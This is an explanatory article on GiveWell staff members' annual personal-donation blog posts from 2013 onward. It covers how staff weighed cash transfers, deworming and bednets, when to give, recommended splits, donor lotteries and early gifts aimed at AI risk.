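# GiveWell staff members' personal donations: the annual blog posts since 2013

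## What the posts are and how they are made

GiveWell is an American nonprofit that searches for charities where an extra donation will do the most good, and publishes its research. Nearly everything it recommends is in global health and poverty. Around December of each year since 2013, staff members have explained on its blog where they are giving their own money and why. Some of the writers did the research behind GiveWell's recommendations, and even they do not always follow its advice.

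GiveWell began with eight friends in finance who wanted to know where to donate. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, they found little public information on whether charities' programs worked, and the private foundations they asked for help refused to share what they had learned. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell as a full-time project. GiveWell (2026) reported raising $616 million in the year to January 2026 and directing $427 million to programs in 32 countries.

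GiveWell is best known for its short list of "top charities". *How We Work* sets out four criteria for the list: evidence that the program works, the good it does per dollar, the charity's ability to use more money, and the charity's openness. GiveWell's researchers search widely, looking at tax records, foundations' grantees and charities that put themselves forward, and keep those that run a promising type of program or publish an unusual amount about themselves. They talk to these charities, examine the most promising in depth, and estimate cost-effectiveness to see whether the program meets the current bar for funding. When the staff posts began, the list had three charities: GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, and two deworming groups, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and the Deworm the World Initiative. By September 2025, *Our Top Charities* listed four, which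 provided malaria medicine, bednets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for vaccination, at an estimated $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Karnofsky (2011), in *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, wrote that this research was constrained in two ways. GiveWell fixed in advance the fields it would consider, and it had to name charities without knowing how much money would follow, so it could pick only those able to use almost any sum well. GiveWell Labs, a new arm, would drop both constraints. It would use a quarter of GiveWell's research time and consider any opportunity in any sector, and donors had promised at least $1 million for whatever it chose. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

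In August 2014, GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky (2014) explained in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the work belonged jointly to GiveWell and Good Ventures and was turning into "something extremely different" from finding evidence-backed charities for the global poor. The two became separate organizations on June 1, 2017. GiveWell sold the project's assets to a new company for $2.65 million. Fifteen employees, including Karnofsky, left for that company, and Hassenfeld became GiveWell's sole executive director. Before the separation, a single staff post could include entries from both people who recommended bednets and people who studied global catastrophes.

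Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the main reason was that outsiders still equated the organization with Good Ventures, although it had begun to work with many other donors. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, worked at GiveWell in 2013 and wrote the third entry in the first staff post.

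GiveWell and Coefficient Giving still have strong ties. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient Giving's, according to a page GiveWell still updates (GiveWell, 2017). The money matters more to readers of the posts, because a staff member who picks a charity from GiveWell's list is usually giving alongside a much larger donor and has to ask what one more small gift adds. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the commitments of Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures to GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028.

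### Terms that recur in the posts

Staff call this problem fungibility. A gift may only replace money that another donor would have given, so its real effect lies elsewhere. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, then at GiveWell, gave an example in *Staff members’ personal donations* (2014). When GiveWell needs money for its own operations, it turns to its biggest supporters, who often reduce their gifts to the recommended charities by the same amount. If an employee gives GiveWell $100 toward its running costs, a large donor may need to give GiveWell $100 less and can send that $100 to the charities, so the employee has in effect paid for bednets.

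Room for more funding is the amount a charity could still use well after other expected donations, and even an excellent charity can have none. In late 2013, GiveWell thought this was true of the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bednets and had been its top charity a year earlier. The foundation had not yet finalized its next distribution, so more money would not have delivered more nets any sooner.

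Regranting means giving money to GiveWell, or to another fund or person, to pass on as they see fit. In 2014 GiveWell recommended splitting each donation among four charities, with 67 percent going to the Against Malaria Foundation. A donor could make four separate gifts in those proportions or give the whole sum to GiveWell for regranting. Eliza Scheffler, another employee, thought regranting was strictly better because if donations exceeded the forecast and one charity reached its maximum, GiveWell could send the rest somewhere more useful.

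The posts also state cost-effectiveness as a multiple of cash, meaning money given to poor households. Cash is the benchmark because it is simple and nearly any sum can be given this way. In 2013 Karnofsky's best guess was that deworming did about three times as much good per dollar as cash. He would have chosen deworming at a multiple of ten and cash at 1.5, but three left him unsure because he thought the evidence was weak.

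Such estimates depend on value judgments as well as evidence. Ben Rachbach wrote in 2014 that he would trade one saved life for a 25 percent income gain for eight people, while most of his colleagues would have required the same gain for about forty. He therefore gave income gains five times as much weight relative to lives saved, which makes deworming look better compared with bednets. But he also estimated that SCI, a deworming charity, was about three times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Most colleagues said five to ten times, so his lower estimate makes deworming look worse.

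### How staff write the entries

Before the staff series began, GiveWell's blog published a similar post by a donor, *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)* (2010), which explains how Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, chose a charity. The first staff post, *Staff members’ personal donations*, appeared on December 12, 2013, with entries from eleven people. *Staff Members’ Personal Donations for Giving Season 2025* (2025) links to a post for every year between 2013 and 2025. An entry may be one paragraph or an essay with subheadings. Writers tend to describe their donations as shares of a giving budget, sometimes as a percentage of income, and very rarely as an amount of money. Coefficient Giving (2025) now publishes a similar post by its own staff and credits GiveWell with the idea.

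According to a note at the end of the 2013 post, Karnofsky wrote the introduction and his own entry and sent them to Hassenfeld, who wrote next. Karnofsky then privately asked the other employees whether they wanted to contribute, whether they wanted to be anonymous, and whether they wanted to see the two founders' entries first. All of them chose to contribute and to read the founders' entries first, and none preferred anonymity. Most of the staff also met without Karnofsky and Hassenfeld to discuss their thinking. The employees sent their entries privately to Karnofsky, and the full draft was circulated for final edits the day before publication.

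In 2014 the process became more collective. Hassenfeld announced the post by email, and staff held three voluntary meetings about where they planned to give. Both founders attended the last one. Contributors sent their drafts to Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and an internal mailing list, so colleagues could read each other's entries before finishing their own. As in 2013, everyone could revise their entry after seeing the full draft.

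The entries are therefore not independent judgments. Of the nine employees who wrote after the founders in 2013, six refer to a colleague's entry, and most of the post follows Karnofsky's framing of the choice (cash or deworming, now or later). If eight people in the post favor the same charity, that is weaker evidence than eight strangers choosing it independently. Still, people disagreed with the founders after reading their entries. Hassenfeld, in his second sentence, rejected Karnofsky's use of the cost-effectiveness estimate. Telleen-Lawton gave to GiveWell itself, which both founders had ruled out for themselves.

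Sharing drafts could also lead staff to make different choices. In 2014 Berger saw from his colleagues' entries that many meant to defer to the recommended allocation, so he moved a little further from it than he had planned, partly to tell readers that "total deference" was the wrong stance. Milan Griffes, a new employee, reasoned in the same post that the largest effect of a staff member's gift might be the signal it sent about GiveWell's process, and stayed close to the recommended allocation. Tyler Heishman also saw following the allocation as an important signal to donors. Such considerations mostly favor agreeing with one's employer, so departing from the recommendation is probably better evidence of a writer's own view than following it, though Berger departed from it partly to send a message.

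Some readers thought the first post showed a lack of confidence in some of the recommended charities. Karen Jeffrey commented in January 2014 that hardly anyone on the staff was giving to two of the three charities GiveWell recommended, and asked whether it should be recommending only one. Berger answered that staff did not think of their own giving "primarily as endorsement", and that he believed everyone would have given to all three if they had. Staff expected each charity to reach its minimum funding target without their help, and considered where an additional dollar would do the most good. A charity's absence from an entry therefore does not show that the writer thought poorly of it. Berger also apologized for not explaining this better in the post.

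Participation has changed more than the format. The whole staff contributed in 2013, but the later posts come from volunteers. Seventeen people took part in 2025, and only four of them had research or program titles. GiveWell reports over 70,000 hours of research a year, which is the work of roughly 35 full-time people. There is no way to tell whether staff who didn't take part give differently.

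### Why they donate from their pay

Karnofsky opened the first post with the case against giving anything that year. He expected better opportunities later, and he expected Good Ventures or others to fund the best ones he knew of. The exception was broadening GiveWell's donor base, but he thought taking a lower salary made more sense than donating to GiveWell. Still, giving nothing to charity "wouldn't feel right". He wanted to meet ordinary standards of generosity before adding his own more debatable ideas, to give in a way that nobody could mistake for helping himself or his circle, and to stay practiced at writing a check purely for other people's benefit.

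Natalie Crispin also wanted to make a habit of giving, because the annual gift was among the year's largest expenses and Crispin admitted to being "trigger-shy" when the time came to pay. Jake Marcus, who had just joined, had planned to give the whole year's budget at once, but realized that discomfort had already led to a smaller budget. Marcus concluded that a gift has to be large enough to hurt a little if it is to make the donor think hard about where it goes.

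Staff cited credibility nearly as often. Berger thought that giving now, rather than saving to give later, would make him a better advocate for giving, and Rachbach and Josh Rosenberg said much the same about persuading friends and family. Berger also wanted to be "eating [my] own dog food", a software industry phrase for using the product one sells. GiveWell asks people to donate based on its research, and an employee who does so makes the same decision as those donors.

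Ian Turner, a reader, objected in the comments to GiveWell's 2013 post that the donations were mostly signaling. He argued that staff members' real contribution was the large amount of potential income they had already given up by working there. If GiveWell paid them slightly less, it could grant the difference to charity itself and save tax. He thought that paying staff money they then donated made a good story but seemed designed for "tax inefficiency." He was right about the tax, because a charitable deduction can reduce income tax but does not refund payroll tax, which in 2013 took 7.65 percent of most wages from the employee and another 7.65 percent from the employer. The point is strongest for employees who donate to GiveWell, as two did that year, and Karnofsky had made the same point about himself in his entry.

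Karnofsky replied that lower pay would show GiveWell how much each person was giving and would tie the gift to GiveWell, unless it found a way to regrant the money, which it had not looked into. Staff would also lose the experience of making decisions as donors. He also did not accept that working at GiveWell was a sacrifice. Forgoing a hedge fund salary felt self-serving to him because he valued what he got in return more than the money, whereas giving to charity did not feel self-serving. He acknowledged that colleagues might see it differently.

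These are good reasons for keeping the arrangement. His answer on signaling is less convincing. He doubted that anyone was donating "primarily, or even partly, for purposes of storytelling", and Turner then said he had not meant to suggest that this was their motive. But in several entries in the same post, staff give credibility with other people as a reason to donate, and Berger wrote of the "rhetorical value" of giving. The writers were open about wanting both to persuade and to help, and the two motives are compatible.

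The posts also generally omit donation amounts, for privacy reasons. A reader named Cody asked whether staff had considered publishing the amounts, or the percentages of income, since more openness might lead others to give more. Karnofsky replied that they had decided against it because if some people disclosed their figures, others might feel pressured to do the same, and many had valid reasons to keep theirs private. Some staff have shared figures anyway. Rachbach reported giving $1,200 to GiveDirectly in 2014 because that was about the cost of one family's transfer, and a few writers mention giving a tenth of their income.

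Without amounts, outsiders cannot total the gifts by charity or cause. A staff member who gives a fifth of a large budget to one cause may give it more money than a colleague who gives it all of a smaller budget. The percentages are also not always comparable, because some are shares of income and others are shares of the year's giving. In 2013, Scheffler and Rosenberg also left gifts such as those to friends' projects or to Wikipedia out of their charitable budgets.

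## 2013 to 2015: cash, deworming or bednets

### Cash over deworming in 2013

GiveWell (2013) set minimum funding targets of $2.5 million for GiveDirectly, $2 million for the Deworm the World Initiative and $1 million for SCI, and Good Ventures covered at least three quarters of each. Staff were therefore deciding where to give beyond the minimums. Deworm the World could use little more money, so most staff were choosing between GiveDirectly's cash transfers and SCI's deworming.

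Karnofsky trusted cash more because he understood GiveDirectly better and thought the main case for deworming rested on "two problematic studies". But his best guess was that deworming did three times as much good per dollar as cash, and that estimate already included a discount for weak evidence, so he could not dismiss it by citing the studies again. A multiple of 1.5 or ten would have settled the matter, but three did not, so he asked several friends what they would do and got mixed answers.

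He also expected further research to make him more pessimistic about deworming, because GiveWell's estimates had generally moved that way. This suggests that his real best guess was already below three, since someone who expects a number to fall should lower it now. He still leaned toward SCI on direct good per dollar alone, but chose GiveDirectly after giving a small weight to less tangible factors. The year before, these had included incentives for charities and the chance to learn from funding them.

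Hassenfeld also gave everything to GiveDirectly, but he put no weight on the estimate. He had run GiveWell's model with two sets of inputs, one favoring deworming over cash and the other the reverse. He thought all the inputs were reasonable, yet he reported in a comment on GiveWell's announcement that the results differed by a factor of about 20 for SCI and about 300 for Deworm the World. Karnofsky's two thresholds, 1.5 and 10, are less than a factor of seven apart, so the model was too imprecise to show where SCI fell relative to them. Still, a very uncertain estimate is some evidence, and Hassenfeld's entry doesn't explain why he gave it no weight.

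Berger found the choice easier than Karnofsky did. He gave the estimate some weight, but thought GiveDirectly's potential influence outweighed it. A donation could help a young organization grow and spread the idea that other aid programs should have to do better than cash. He thought this could fail if GiveWell's donors moved on when the recommendations changed, leaving GiveDirectly with one good year, or if GiveDirectly concentrated on moving more money and neglected experiments, such as finding the best size for a transfer.

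All eleven writers in GiveWell's 2013 post planned to give something to GiveDirectly. Sean Conley split his donation between GiveDirectly and SCI because he thought there was too much uncertainty to make a robust choice between them.

### Giving now or later

Staff disagreed more about timing. In 2011, Karnofsky had favored giving a set percentage of income every year. In GiveWell's *Give now or give later?*, he guessed that money given to poor people earns a higher return than savings, because people with more resources can create more for themselves and those around them. A reader, Ron Noble, raised a known paradox in the comments: if investing for a year lets a donor save more lives, the same is true the next year, so the donor never gives. Karnofsky replied that the paradox disappears if saving lives earns a return of its own.

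By 2013, GiveWell thought bednets were several times as cost-effective as cash. It had dropped the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a bednet charity, only because AMF was slow to commit its money, a problem that one or two large distributions could solve. Howie Lempel, another employee, called this a temporary dip in the quality of the recommendations. He expected better options soon because GiveWell had learned of AMF's problem late in the year and had recently doubled its staff.

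In the comments on GiveWell's *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, Carl Shulman, a researcher active in effective altruism, made a more general case for waiting. Good Ventures was holding back nearly all its money for better opportunities, he argued, and would presumably do the same with another $10,000, so a committed donor who trusted its judgment should wait too. The donor could put the money in a donor-advised fund, which gives the tax deduction now and lets the donor choose the charity later.

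In *Some considerations against saving for next year*, Telleen-Lawton agreed that AMF's possible return was the best argument for waiting, but called it a gamble. He doubted that GiveWell would otherwise find a better charity within a year, and he expected Good Ventures to take the most urgent opportunities that GiveWell Labs found. He also thought that most of the movement's long-run impact would come from people who had not yet joined it. A simple rule, such as giving what you can each year to the best opportunities you can find, would be easier for them to copy than well-timed saving.

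Five of the eleven saved part of their budget. Berger, Rosenberg, Rachbach and Lempel each saved half, and Marcus planned to put most of the year's budget in a donor-advised fund. Rosenberg publicly promised to give the rest by the next giving season so that he would not keep waiting for the perfect charity. Lempel acknowledged that saving meant breaking a pledge to give a certain percentage of his income every year.

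A reader named Anjali Manly was "shocked and disappointed" that people who studied giving all day would postpone it, and asked whether the saved money would get lost in the next year's budget. Berger replied that nobody was holding back everything. He was waiting mainly because he hoped AMF could use more money within about six months, and he kept the savings in a separate account. Karen Jeffrey then objected, much as Noble had in 2011, that if future opportunities always look better, the donor never gives. Berger answered that 2013 was exceptional and that he would not have made the same argument a year earlier.

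This answers Jeffrey well because it ties the delay to a specific event with a rough date. He was less accurate when he reassured Manly that all staff were giving a large portion of their planned amount to top charities that year. Marcus's entry described the top charities' share as the smaller part, and a year later Marcus reported having saved about half.

AMF committed about $8.4 million to bednet distributions in 2014 and returned to the list, which was the event they were waiting for. Rosenberg and Marcus gave their savings and their full 2014 budgets to GiveWell for regranting. Rachbach gave most of his to AMF and felt "vindicated", while Lempel split his donation between AMF and GiveWell. Berger used his savings to help start WaitList Zero, a group that supports living kidney donors.

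GiveWell's *Our updated top charities*, published in December 2014, estimated that bednets were five to ten times as cost-effective as cash. If so, the staff who had saved their donations gained a great deal by waiting. But it gave the same range for SCI's deworming, which they could have funded in 2013. The 2013 estimate already favored deworming, and a new study had since strengthened the case for it. Staff who waited for bednets were mostly waiting for a cost-effective charity whose evidence they also trusted.

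GiveWell later faced the same complaint about its own decisions. *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* (Beasley, 2021) reported a backlash when GiveWell held money back until it could find more cost-effective uses than cash transfers.

### Following the recommended split in 2014

With AMF back, GiveWell told donors what percentage of their gifts to give to each charity. It based the percentages on the roughly $7.5 million it expected to influence from individuals over four months. It wanted $5 million of that to go to AMF, $1 million each to SCI and GiveDirectly, and $500,000 to Deworm the World. These amounts depended on what other donors would give as well as on the quality of the charities. GiveWell wanted AMF to receive $10 million in total, and Good Ventures had already promised half.

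Hassenfeld gave GiveDirectly more than three times its recommended share. Berger made smaller changes.

| | Recommended | Hassenfeld | Berger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation | 67% | 45% | 70% |
| GiveDirectly | 13% | 45% | 10% |
| SCI | 13% | 5% | 10% |
| Deworm the World | 7% | 5% | 0% |
| GiveWell's own costs | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Hassenfeld still gave less weight than his colleagues did to the cost-effectiveness models and more to how well a charity was run. He had often found apparently easy goals harder to reach than he expected, and concluded that excellent organizations were much more likely to succeed. GiveWell's own review, which gave his view some support, rated GiveDirectly strongest and SCI weakest on transparency and monitoring, and GiveWell was unsure how SCI had spent its money.

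Staff also had to decide whether to copy the recommended split. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other will fill it, they can give their money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait. GiveWell preferred that they be honest and each pay half.

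GiveWell had just dealt with a donor who planned to give SCI $1 million. The donor thought SCI could use $8.3 million in total, while GiveWell put the maximum at $6.3 million. If GiveWell had counted the gift and sent $1 million less of other people's money to SCI, the charity would have ended up with about $6.3 million, as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had not mentioned the gift until the end of the season, SCI would have had $7.3 million. They agreed on a target of $6.8 million. According to the blog post *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016), a gift can still replace some of the large donor's money when a gap is shared. If an unfilled gap carries over to the next year, a gift made now leaves less for that donor to fill later.

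In GiveWell's 2014 post, Griffes described two ways for an individual to respond, and saw merit in both. Donors can give as if they controlled everyone's donations, by following the recommended split and not trying to exploit timing or inside information. Or they can treat giving as a market, wait to see what others do and give where the next dollar helps most. Telleen-Lawton and Rebecca Raible, a new employee, thought donors should give as they would like others with similar goals to give. Rachbach wanted SCI to receive a decent share of everyone's donations but gave it nothing, because he thought his own next dollar would do more good at AMF.

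Rachbach's approach works for one small donor whose choice nobody else copies. If every donor reasoned this way from the same information, AMF would receive more than its maximum and SCI would fall short. Staff explained their choices publicly for other donors to read, so they had more reason than most donors to worry about this.

Six of the thirteen followed the split exactly, most of them by giving to GiveWell for regranting. Crispin had four concerns about the split, including whether AMF should get more and whether SCI could use the money well, but followed it because several people had reviewed the research and staff had debated it in several rounds. Crispin also worried about bias from having worked much more on AMF and SCI than on the other charities. Heishman, too, trusted the process over his own intuitions, and added that staff disagreed mainly about the shares, which mattered much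 less than choosing the right charities.

Berger's deliberate departure from the recommendation was small. He gave to GiveWell's costs and gave nothing to Deworm the World, so following the recommendation for the rest would have meant 64 percent for AMF and 13 percent each for SCI and GiveDirectly. He rounded these to 70, 10 and 10 because he did not think GiveWell's targets were precise to within a few percent.

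A reader, Uri Katz, asked in the comments why anyone should depart from the recommendation, and why a compromise among several well-informed people wouldn't be better than the view of any one of them. Another reader, Rob Bensinger, suggested that staff might have sound intuitions they could not yet put into words, have different values, or want to show donors how uncertain the recommendation was. Berger confirmed that the last of these was his own reason.

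Katz accepted only that one. He replied that colleagues have intuitions too, and that a good compromise should already include them. Bensinger answered that GiveWell has to defend its recommendations in public and so may give too little weight to hunches it cannot explain. He thought this might be why many staff gave less to deworming than GiveWell recommended.

On values, Bensinger pointed to theorems showing that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's beliefs should end up with the same beliefs, but no such theorem exists for preferences. Katz thought this missed his point, which was that people can be wrong about what they value, so someone unsure of their own values should give some weight to other people's.

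Katz's argument is good advice for an employee who has no settled view, but it is weaker for someone like Rachbach, who had published how he weighed income against lives and knew that most colleagues disagreed. Katz also noticed that individual choices, added together, produce something like a compromise, which makes it less important for each donor to follow the group.

### Bednets in 2015

Most of this disagreement disappeared a year later. Of the nineteen writers in GiveWell's *Staff members’ personal donations for giving season 2015* (2015), sixteen planned to give to AMF, including seven who gave only to AMF. Raible gave most of her budget to GiveWell for regranting and expected that money to go to AMF.

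This was partly because GiveWell had simplified the choice. It advised Good Ventures to give substantial grants to all four top charities, then ranked the charities by the value of filling their remaining funding gaps. To donors who wanted a recommended allocation, it named only the top-ranked charity, AMF. Crispin welcomed no longer having to guess how other individuals would give. Karnofsky was still tempted to give to GiveDirectly, which he considered the strongest organization, but Good Ventures had given GiveDirectly enough to keep developing.

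Hassenfeld also gave his whole donation to AMF. GiveWell had spent months debating its cost-effectiveness model and had encouraged all staff to enter their own values in it. Staff strongly agreed that cash was significantly less cost-effective than bednets or deworming, which persuaded him to give the estimates more weight, although he remained ambivalent about their assumptions. The agreement partly answered his objection from 2013, because cash still came out behind even though reasonable inputs might give very different multiples. But his colleagues used the same studies and the same model, so their agreement could not rule out an error in either.

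Karnofsky gave up more of his own view. His analysis made deworming look solidly better than bednets, but the two came out roughly equal in the staff exercise. He had already had ample opportunity to persuade his colleagues, and he took their disagreement as a reason to doubt himself.

Later research narrowed the gap but did not reverse the ranking. GiveWell's *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers* (2024) raised the estimated cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly's main program to three to four times the previous figure. GiveWell still thought the programs it funded were at least twice as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's, compared with the five to ten times it had claimed for bednets in 2014. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) attributes some of the benefits in the new estimate to recipients' neighbors.

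Berger's case for bednets did not rely on a comparison with cash. He estimated that AMF could avert a child's death for around $3,000, while common estimates put the value of a statistical life in the United States at about $5 million. Economists derive that value from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The ratio is about 1,700 to one, and would still exceed 300 to one if AMF's true cost were five times higher. It compares a cost with a willingness to pay, but it shows how little a donor would have to spend on something that Americans value very highly.

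He also expected other funders or genetically modified mosquitoes to close the bednet gap within about a decade, which made giving more urgent. That forecast was too optimistic, because bednets were still on GiveWell's list in September 2025.

Some entries had little to do with the choice between cash, deworming and bednets. David Roodman, a researcher, gave half his donations to AMF because he trusted his colleagues, and a sixth to the Country Dance and Song Society, which had changed his life when he was young. Griffes, who thought he had been "overzealous" in 2014, gave substantially less in 2015 so that he could build up savings.

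### Farm animals, and no gifts for AI risk

The main cause outside global health was farm animals. In 2013 Scheffler made a small donation to Mercy for Animals, which investigates farms undercover. She expected new bills restricting such investigations and thought the group was well placed to fight them. But she based her view mostly on one conversation with its director, so she paid for the gift out of money she would otherwise have spent on herself or saved. Rachbach and Lempel considered similar gifts that year but held off, and nobody reported one in 2014.

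Lewis Bollard, who worked on farm animal welfare for the Open Philanthropy Project, gave only to that cause in 2015. He wrote that people slaughtered about 70 billion land animals a year, while fewer than 100 advocates worked full-time to reduce their suffering, on less than $30 million a year. He gave most of the money to three groups whose results he trusted, including Mercy for Animals, and the rest to about a dozen riskier ones.

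Claire Zabel expected to split her giving between farm animals and Raising for Effective Giving, which persuaded poker players to pledge part of their winnings to charity. She sat on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, one of the groups she was considering. She suspected that people greatly underestimate how bad factory farming is, partly because admitting it would be inconvenient. Catherine Hollander set aside 5 percent for farm animals. Raible reserved at least 10 percent for causes outside global health, partly because of Zabel's arguments for giving to groups that GiveWell did not recommend.

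No entry in these three years directs money to reducing risks from AI. The closest were unrestricted gifts to GiveWell, which spent about half its 2014 budget on the Open Philanthropy Project, whose research included global catastrophes. Sophie Monahan wrote in 2015 that she put little value on many future opportunities in global catastrophic risks, and gave to AMF. Elsewhere in effective altruism, some donors were already seriously considering funding work on such risks. In *Where I'm giving and why*, MacAskill (2013) named the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival, among his three strongest candidates, though he preferred to give to the Centre for Effective Altruism.

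## 2016 to 2018: the first gifts for AI risk and the long-term future

The first donation in the posts that was meant partly to address AI risk came from Nick Beckstead, who worked for the Open Philanthropy Project. GiveWell's *Staff members' personal donations for giving season 2016* (2016) describes his gift to the EA (effective altruism) Giving Group, a donor-advised fund. He controlled the fund jointly with an anonymous private donor, who supplied the vast majority of the money. They had worked together since 2012 and met every three weeks to choose grants to effective altruist organizations and to groups trying to prevent global catastrophes, especially any that advanced AI might cause.

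The fund had given most to the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Life Institute, the career advice group 80,000 Hours and Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise part of their earnings to charity. Of these, only the Future of Life Institute works mainly on catastrophic risks such as AI. Beckstead published a list of past grants without amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went to AI.

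He preferred the fund to top charities mainly because his top priority was improving the world's long-term future. He also thought that supporting the effective altruism community had a good chance of producing a "multiplier effect", eventually leading to more donations to top charities and other causes he valued. A donor who cared only about global health could accept that second reason.

But Beckstead's side project had fewer good opportunities left to fund, because Open Philanthropy had begun making grants in the same areas, often on his recommendation. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Daniel Dewey spent all his time on AI risk, and several others, including Beckstead and Helen Toner, spent part of theirs.

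Beckstead invited readers to contribute to the fund. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a couple who try to donate half their income, contributed in 2016. They split their donations evenly between charities that do good directly and more speculative options. In *2017 Donations* (2017), Kaufman planned to give part of the speculative half to the new EA Community Fund. Beckstead also managed this fund, and Kaufman considered it a more formal continuation of the first one.

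### Karnofsky and the political campaigns

Karnofsky's personal giving was very small compared with the sums he advised on. In 2016 he used it to do things that larger donors couldn't or wouldn't do, and to meet his own standards for being an ethical person. Earlier that year he had given to a political campaign, which served the first purpose because individual contributions are limited.

He saw no other opportunity of that kind suited to the size of his donation. He considered saving the money or entering a donor lottery, but leaned toward giving it to someone who shared his values but thought differently enough to notice opportunities he would miss. Beckstead's fund was one of several possibilities, and he had not yet decided.

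For the second purpose, he planned to give a portion to top charities, split as recommended. He would not have felt ethical giving little or nothing to people in need to save as much as possible for "adversarial projects", such as political campaigns, or speculative ones, such as work on AI. This is his entry's only mention of AI.

Later that month, in GiveWell's *Front-loading my personal giving this year* (2016), Karnofsky announced that he would give two years' worth of donations at once and skip 2017, mainly for tax reasons. President-elect Trump had proposed lower tax rates, which would make deductions worth less, and a much higher standard deduction, the amount taxpayers can subtract from their income without listing individual deductions. Donations save tax only if a person's listed deductions exceed that amount. For example, if the standard deduction is $12,000, a donor with no other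 deductions saves no tax by giving $10,000 a year, but by giving $20,000 every second year could deduct $8,000 more than the standard deduction in those years.

Karnofsky also thought the opportunities were unlikely to improve. Top charities already had room for very large donations, and he hoped more donors would eventually fund the projects that he or Good Ventures would miss. In his one-sentence entry in Open Philanthropy's 2017 staff post, he wrote that he had front-loaded his giving and so was not giving that year.

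Neither Karnofsky nor Beckstead reported a direct gift to an AI safety organization. Karnofsky's entries don't even establish that he gave to Beckstead's fund.

More staff gave to political campaigns in 2016 than to AI risk. Hassenfeld gave a significant portion of his annual donation to a campaign, Rosenberg gave 30 percent of his giving budget, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, gave about 55 percent of hers. None of the three named the campaign, and neither did Karnofsky. After the election, Crispin set aside a small amount for "good citizenship" donations out of concern about growing illiberalism. Crispin did not expect the money to make a difference, but hoped that giving it would prompt serious thought and conversations with people who knew more.

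### The donor lottery

Cotra, Toner and Telleen-Lawton entered a donor lottery set up by Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Donors pay into a pool, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning equals their share of the pool.

For example, a donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5 percent chance of directing all $100,000. On average, the donor directs $5,000, the same amount as by giving alone. But only the winner needs to research where to give, so if choosing well takes 40 hours, the donor spends an average of two.

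Cotra also thought a large gift could do things a small one could not, such as start a new program at a charity. A lottery entry doesn't show which cause a donor favors. Cotra leaned weakly toward Animal Charity Evaluators, mostly because of one conversation with Bollard. Toner's list included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, but also groups opposing authoritarianism, a refugee charity and Animal Charity Evaluators.

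According to Christiano's *Donor lottery details* (2017), 18 people contributed $45,650 to a donor lottery. He had planned a $100,000 pool, but reduced it to the amount participants had paid so that one of them was certain to win and he took no risk. Telleen-Lawton, who won, put in $5,050, Toner $2,500 and Cotra $2,200. Raible put in $2,000, although her entry in the 2016 post had said that a lottery would be logistically difficult for her that year. The entries in the posts are mostly plans, and people sometimes did something else.

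Karnofsky liked the idea of a lottery, but thought it was better to reallocate the money to another person if the donor had someone suitable in mind. Both methods let fewer people put more effort into larger gifts, but reallocating lets the donor choose someone with good judgment instead of leaving the choice to chance. The chosen person could also enter the lottery. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 suggestions for individual donors, Beckstead likewise ranked giving to a better-informed person above a lottery, which he recommended to people who didn't know whom to trust.

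### Lives, income and deworming

Most writers still supported global health. Thirteen of the twenty in GiveWell's 2016 post gave or planned to give at least something to top charities. Others had quite different priorities. Chris Somerville's largest gift went to the University of California, Berkeley, partly because many of its students come from low-income families, as Somerville did.

GiveWell recommended giving 75 percent to AMF and 25 percent to SCI. In 2013 staff had disagreed mainly about how much to trust the evidence, but by 2016 they also disagreed openly about values. Monahan gave everything to GiveDirectly because she valued raising incomes, relative to preventing the deaths of very young children, more than her colleagues did. She was also more skeptical of deworming. With her inputs, GiveWell's model estimated that the other top charities were 0.3 to 2.2 times as cost-effective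 as GiveDirectly. She considered those differences too small to trust, and GiveDirectly had a larger funding shortfall than the others.

Raible used the same model with her own value judgments and found that AMF was only as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, while SCI was eight times as cost-effective. Chelsea Tabart valued health more highly than income and saw less difference in value between young children's lives and adults' lives. These judgments favored Malaria Consortium, which gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season.

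Tabart split the budget equally between Malaria Consortium and StrongMinds, which treats depression in Uganda through group talk therapy. Isabel Arjmand learned about StrongMinds from Tabart and planned to support it too, and Laura Muñoz cited both of them when considering a gift. Sharing drafts could spread an idea as well as help people agree on GiveWell's recommendation.

Rosenberg had been the main researcher reviewing Malaria Consortium and thought it was roughly as cost-effective as AMF and SCI. He noted that in most staff members' estimates, at least 60 percent of AMF's benefits came from preventing adult deaths and improving children's development, for which the evidence was limited. But GiveWell knew much less about Malaria Consortium, and Rosenberg acknowledged that researchers might become biased toward charities they work with. He followed the recommended allocation for his gifts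 to top charities.

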